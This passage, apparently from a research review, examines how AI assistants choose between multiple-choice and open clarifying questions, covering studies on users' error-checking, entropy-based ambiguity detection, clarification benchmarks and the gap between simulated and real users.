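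Acceptance rose mainly when the error was in a part the questions had covered. People who answered questions accepted 60% of those recommendations unchanged, compared with 43% when the error was in the part nobody had asked about, which is close to the 39% for people who answered no questions.

People also had to write down what they wanted changed, which shows whether they had spotted the errors. Those who had answered questions named 23% of the errors in the parts they had been asked about and 37% of the errors elsewhere. Overall, they named 30%, which was not significantly different from the 38% named by the group without questions. The evidence that people missed more errors therefore comes from comparing different parts of a recommendation within the group that answered questions.

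Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that people in conversation ask and answer questions until they believe they understand each other well enough to go on, which linguists call grounding. Someone who has discussed installation with the assistant may therefore feel that it is settled, although they discussed only who would do it, not the deadline. The second is that the paragraph on installation looked right because it matched what the person had just asked for, so they read it less closely.

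The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the program chose the unasked preference at random. A paragraph that didn't suit the person might have made them look harder and find the error. Familiarity could also explain some of the faster reading, since people had already thought about two of the three parts.

Faster acceptance isn't always bad. Answering questions mainly made people more willing to accept recommendations, and they were about as good at telling correct ones from faulty ones with or without the questions. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 24 percentage points after answering questions and 22 points without them.

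How much that matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If one recommendation in ten is faulty and people behave as they did in the experiment, those who had answered questions would accept about 68 correct recommendations and 5 faulty ones out of 100, compared with 55 and 4 for those who hadn't. The 13 additional correct recommendations may be worth one more mistake if the worst outcome is a door locking late, but not if the mistake deletes a wedding album.

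The real consequences might be smaller, because participants didn't have to live with their decisions and someone spending their own money might check more carefully. They might also be larger, because these errors were fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of this kind, but only one found a factual error that required checking the sources.

### Would an open question have the same effect?

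Zheng and colleagues compared asking two-option questions with asking none, so their results can't show that multiple-choice questions make people less careful than open-ended ones do, or even that the options contributed to any drop in care.

Both explanations would also apply to typed answers. A person who writes "I'd like to install it myself" and then reads a recommendation for a lock that is easy to install has also had a successful exchange about installation. They might feel even better understood because the assistant responded to their own words, which could make the effect stronger.

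There is also a reason to expect the opposite. The menu focused on two ways of installing a lock and didn't mention the deadline. Someone answering "How would you like to handle the installation?" might write "I'll do it myself, as long as it gets here by Friday". The deadline would then be fresh in their mind when they read the recommendation, and the assistant would have seen it twice. But many people would just type "myself".

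Researchers could settle this by adding a third group that answers open questions on the same subjects. They would need to give all three groups recommendations with the same errors, then measure both how many errors people find and how satisfied they feel. Satisfaction alone would be misleading, because in this experiment it went up as checking went down. Tix's users and the people who preferred the Wayfinding AI could have been just as happy with answers they had checked less.

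Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work more thoroughly in the areas it has asked about, since the user is least likely to catch a mistake there. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which parts rest on assumptions. They warn against simply marking a subject as "covered", because that might make people even less likely to check it again.

They also suggest that, after producing a result, the assistant ask a question that prompts the user to look back at the requirements. Suppose the user with the photos folder has said to leave the wedding pictures alone, and the assistant has asked whether to keep the newest or the sharpest copy of each duplicate. The user will probably notice if it keeps the wrong copies, but may not notice that 90 of the files on the deletion list are from the wedding. At that point, "Does this list include anything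 you told me not to touch?" would be a more useful question than "Shall I go ahead?"

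## Whether models can choose the right form of question

To choose the right form of question, an assistant has to estimate how many readings of the request are plausible, since a multiple-choice question can list two or three but not thirty. It also has to judge which differences between readings matter. A user who wants one photos folder per year may not have said whether to name them "2025" or "Photos 2025", but that is hardly worth asking about.

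### Estimating how many readings are plausible

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, have a model simulate the user. Their method, Intent-Sim, has four steps:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It answers that question ten times as the user might, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
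4. A program calculates the entropy of the groups.

In one example, someone wants a French translation of "There, on the trunk." The model asks, "What type of trunk are you referring to?" Of the simulated answers, 60% describe part of a car and 40% describe a suitcase or chest. The entropy is:

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

Another request is for the number of Grammy awards Whitney Houston has. The simulated answers split 80% to 20% between awards won and nominations, an entropy of 0.72 bits. If an assistant could ask about only one of these requests, it should therefore choose the one about the trunk.

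Zhang and Choi use the entropy only to decide whether to ask, but the groups could also help decide which form of question to use. If the answers fall into two groups, the assistant could offer those two as a short menu, while ten answers in ten different groups would suggest an open question.

The wording of the simulated question affects this estimate. The question about the trunk was open, but the one about Whitney Houston offered two options, and the simulated answers repeated one or the other. If an assistant tested the photos request with "Should I sort by date or remove duplicates?", it would probably find two groups of answers, however many readings the request had. It should make the estimate with an open question, even if it then asks the user a multiple-choice one.

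The ten simulated users can answer an open question only with readings that the model can think of, so their agreement can be as misleading as the agreement among Saparina and Lapata's sampled answers. This method is likely to overlook the user with the receipts, who has the most to gain from an open question.

Intent-Sim's results were modest. Zhang and Choi tested it on GPT-3 and two versions of LLaMA-2, all now several years old. They measured how often each method ranked a request that would benefit from a clarifying question above one that wouldn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations of model and task.

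The task is hard partly because a model can be uncertain about what the user means or about the answer itself, and a clarifying question helps only with the first.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) instead measures disagreement between answers. Several different models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If the entropy of the groups is at least 0.45, the method provisionally treats the request as unclear. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and yet another settles any conflict between the two verdicts.

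CLAIM then writes several questions about an unclear request, each about a different kind of missing information. For "Recommend some coffee shops", one question might ask about the location and another about the budget. A simulated user answers each question, the original models answer the request again, and CLAIM picks the question whose answer reduces entropy the most. It does this in advance to produce examples for training a single model to decide in one step.

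This is close to how information gain was calculated for the photos request, except that CLAIM scores each question on one simulated answer instead of averaging over all possible answers. CLAIM varies the subject of the question rather than its form, and its score doesn't account for the user's effort. An open question could therefore score well because a simulated user gave a long, precise reply, even if most people would have typed only a few words.

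Similar methods could test whether the options in a multiple-choice question lead to different results. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a procedure that writes a clarification for each candidate answer to a question and then has the model answer ten more times with that clarification added. An assistant could use this to find redundant options, such as "Remove duplicates" and "Free up space" when both would make it delete the same files.

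### How often models ask at all

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information in two stages from real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, in "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", they first replaced the purpose with "Work on this article" and kept the details. They then removed the details too, leaving "Help me work on this article".

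The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models asked a question in response to 0.8% to 8.8% of the requests with an unclear purpose, and 1.2% to 10.8% of those that had also lost details. Larger models weren't consistently more likely to ask.

The test counts any immediate answer to a vague request as a mistake, which is stricter than OpenAI's guidance. When it is clear that the user wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications, a model can reasonably guess that they want a summary. "Help me work on this article" gives much less information, yet the models still rarely asked for clarification.

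The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question before and after the researchers tried to change its behaviour.

| Version | Purpose unclear | Purpose and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructions that encourage asking | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
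| Trained by comparing questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instructions made the model ask clarifying questions more often, but it questioned complete requests about as often as vague ones. The model learned to distinguish between the two through training.

In the most successful training method, a stronger model that can see the missing information proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answers them. Each question's score is a reward for the details it brings out immediately, plus the average value of the conversations that could follow. The model being trained then learns to prefer questions that scored higher than others at the same point.

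The improvement was smaller outside the researchers' own test. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, the trained model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. This increase is large, but it doesn't show that the model had learned when to ask in general.

The reward also encourages the model to ask about several details at once, as in "What should I do with the article, and what should I focus on?" The simulated user reveals every hidden detail that the question covers, whereas a person might answer only the first half. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and that the gains are probably an upper bound. The simulated user's preferences are also fixed in advance, so the training can't teach a model how to help someone who is still deciding.

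### A rule for choosing the form

A model can also follow a fixed rule about form. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, use one based on the number of plausible options:

- With two or three options, the assistant describes each briefly or gives its answer, then asks which one the user means.
- With four to eight, it lists them without further explanation.
- With more than eight, or when it can't list them, it asks an open question.

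For example, a user who asks about the rewards of "this credit card" just after hearing about two cards is asked to choose between them. A user who asks about "the American poet's work" after a conversation about many poets is asked, "Which American poet are you referring to?"

The instructions in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) lean further towards open questions. In the sample conversation, the user asks where the City-County Building is, and the assistant replies, "Which city or location do you mean?" The instructions discourage listing every possible meaning first. In both cases the researchers chose the form, so a good score may show only that a model can follow their preference.

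The rule from He and colleagues is easy to apply when the options come from a document or an earlier message. It works less well for the photos folder, because it depends on how many options the model has found, which may be very different from how many there are. The assistant can list three readings, so it would offer a menu even if a fifth of users want something else.

He and colleagues score the questions by having another model classify each one as open or closed. A question counts as open if the user could give an answer outside a fixed list. It qualifies if it introduces the options with "such as", "like" or "including", or ends the list with "other". By this definition, "Would you like me to sort by date, remove duplicates or do something else?" is open, although this report would call it a menu with a write-in option. A count of open questions made this way would include many menus.

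The scoring also does little to reward a model for choosing the better form. It measures whether the listed options are correct much more than whether the model should have listed any. In one example, the reference question is "Which park are you interested in?", but a model that names four parks, adds "and others" and asks which one the user means also gets a perfect score.

The table compares some of the models. The second column shows how often they recognized that an ambiguous request needed a question. The third shows how often they asked no question about a request that only looked ambiguous, such as a question about "this division" from someone who had already named their division. The last column shows the average share of the reference options that the model's question covered, counting only the ambiguous requests it recognized.

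| Model | Recognized ambiguous requests | Left clear ones alone | Covered the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 48.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 92.4% | 69.8% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 78.8% | 63.3% | 87.1% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 26.9% | 55.7% | 72.2% |
| Granite-4.1-3B after training | 91.3% | 96.2% | 85.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked too often here, while the models that Zhang and colleagues tested hardly asked at all. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. He and colleagues told every model that its job was to decide whether the user's question was ambiguous, which makes models more likely to ask. The training also depended on examples of requests that look ambiguous but aren't. When the researchers removed these examples from the training of another small Granite model, its accuracy on such requests fell from 87.3% to 35.4%.

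Some models' questions covered fewer of the possible options when those options came from retrieved documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's questions covered 63.9% of these options, compared with 90.7% for the trained Granite-4.1-3B. Assuming every option is equally likely, a menu with 63.9% coverage would lead to the right task 82% of the time if half of the users whose option was missing wrote in an answer, and 68% if one in ten did.

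### Telling a model what a question costs

The best response also depends on how much the user minds being interrupted. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to take this as an input. It can answer directly, give several answers or ask a question, and it tries to maximize:

Reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

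Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question, and β is the penalty for each word. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20. A high β makes the model less likely to list several answers, so it would suit a small screen or a voice assistant.

The researchers trained the model on conversations with a simulated user who knew the intended reading. For each request and pair of penalties, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings. Averaging kept the model from learning to guess just because one guess had been lucky.

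The table shows how often models asked a question about general-knowledge requests as the cost rose.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but it too often gave several answers, which lowered its reward. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training.

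Berant and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but their method could apply a larger one to questions that take more effort to answer. In one version of the photos example, the open question led to the right task six percentage points more often than the menu did. An assistant should then ask the open question unless its penalty is more than six points larger than the menu's. The right penalties are hard to determine. Berant and colleagues supply them as numbers and leave inferring them from users' preferences to future work.

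### Finding the facts that change the plan

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the result. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Ask2Decide that separates these two effects. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates.

In each task, an AI agent receives a goal and a set of records. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, knows several facts that are missing from the records. The agent can ask questions and use planning software before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

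In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, although the records suggest 11:40, and that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Only the first fact changes the best plan, though both sound equally important.

Tang and colleagues calculate the value of knowing a fact from the loss of each possible plan, which is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out:

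Value = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

An agent that doesn't know a fact has to choose one plan for both cases. The formula finds the plan whose worse case is least bad. If one plan is best in both cases, the value is 0, so the agent has no reason to ask.

In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about it has no value. Knowing about a change in the price of maltose is worth 0.093, because that change alters the best blend.

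The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. Vehicle 1's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 to one that has learned all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the value rises from 0 to 0.141. An assistant should therefore reconsider its questions after each answer instead of ranking them all at the start.

The table shows results for four models with a simulated operator. The last two columns show the share of facts of each kind that each model learned before submitting its first plan.

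| Model | Average questions | First plans that couldn't work | Facts that change the plan | Similar facts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. The models could solve most of the problems but didn't find out what the problems were. The three models that asked regularly learned the important facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the unimportant ones, and with so few tasks even that difference is uncertain.

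Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the facts that changed the plan and 39% of similar facts that didn't. A model this poor at choosing what to ask about would gain little from choosing a better form of question. It could ask a well-worded multiple-choice question about vehicle 2 and still send vehicle 1 on a route that was too long.

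### How real users differ from simulated ones

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent in every session. The participants weren't planning experts, so they had notes of the hidden facts, a check on each plan and optional hints about which note a question concerned.

People and an uncalibrated simulated user, given only the notes and basic instructions, differed most clearly in their replies to a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated user left out that fact in 7% of its replies. People's replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters compared with 35.

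The simulated user was more helpful than people mainly in correcting mistakes. People revealed slightly more facts per reply, 1.36 compared with 1.24. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of those with the simulated user. By the final plan, the figures were 8% and 6%.

Customer-service tests show a more general gap between simulated users and people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks about flights and shop orders. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

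People tended to give details gradually. A typical participant might ask for help with a return under the name Sarah, while a customer simulated by GPT-4o gives a full name, email address, order number and date. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. The participants were playing a role, so customers with real orders might behave differently.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulated user more realistic by describing these differences in its instructions. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

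Tang and colleagues had more success with a simulated operator based on their recorded sessions. It first chooses a way to respond, using rates taken from people's behaviour, then selects the facts and writes a reply of a suitable length. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate.

### Could simulated users favour open questions?

These studies didn't compare menus with open questions, so we can only infer whether simulated users affect the choice between them. The main reason to expect an effect is that users have to compose their own answers to open questions. A simulated user can write a complete answer without getting tired, and often gives details that a person would leave out. An assistant trained on such replies will overestimate how well open questions work with people.

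Suppose an assistant asks, "What would you like the folder to look like?" A simulated user might reply that they want one folder per trip, no duplicates, all originals kept and receipts put aside, while a person might type "by trip". If the reward is the number of details a question brings out, the open question scores four with the simulated user and one with the person. A menu that allows one choice scores one with either.

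The effort that a menu saves also counts for nothing unless the researchers charge more for questions that are harder to answer.

Simulated users can also make menus look better than they are, if they use the write-in option as reliably as the simulated user in Ge and colleagues' test did. The bias towards open questions should therefore be strongest when the reward counts extra details or the menus have no write-in option.

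Some tests may be biased against broad open questions. In Ask2Decide, the operator answers only questions about a specific object, because asking "any other constraints?" would otherwise reveal every fact. A real dispatcher might well answer that question with "yes, vehicle 1 has to be back by ten".

A more realistic simulated user doesn't necessarily change the results much. When Tang and colleagues switched DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the uncalibrated operator to the one based on people, the number of unworkable first plans rose only from 14 to 16 out of 24. But the model was already trained, so this can't show what it would have learned from more realistic replies. Researchers could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with each kind of simulated user, letting both choose freely between menus and open questions, and testing them with people.
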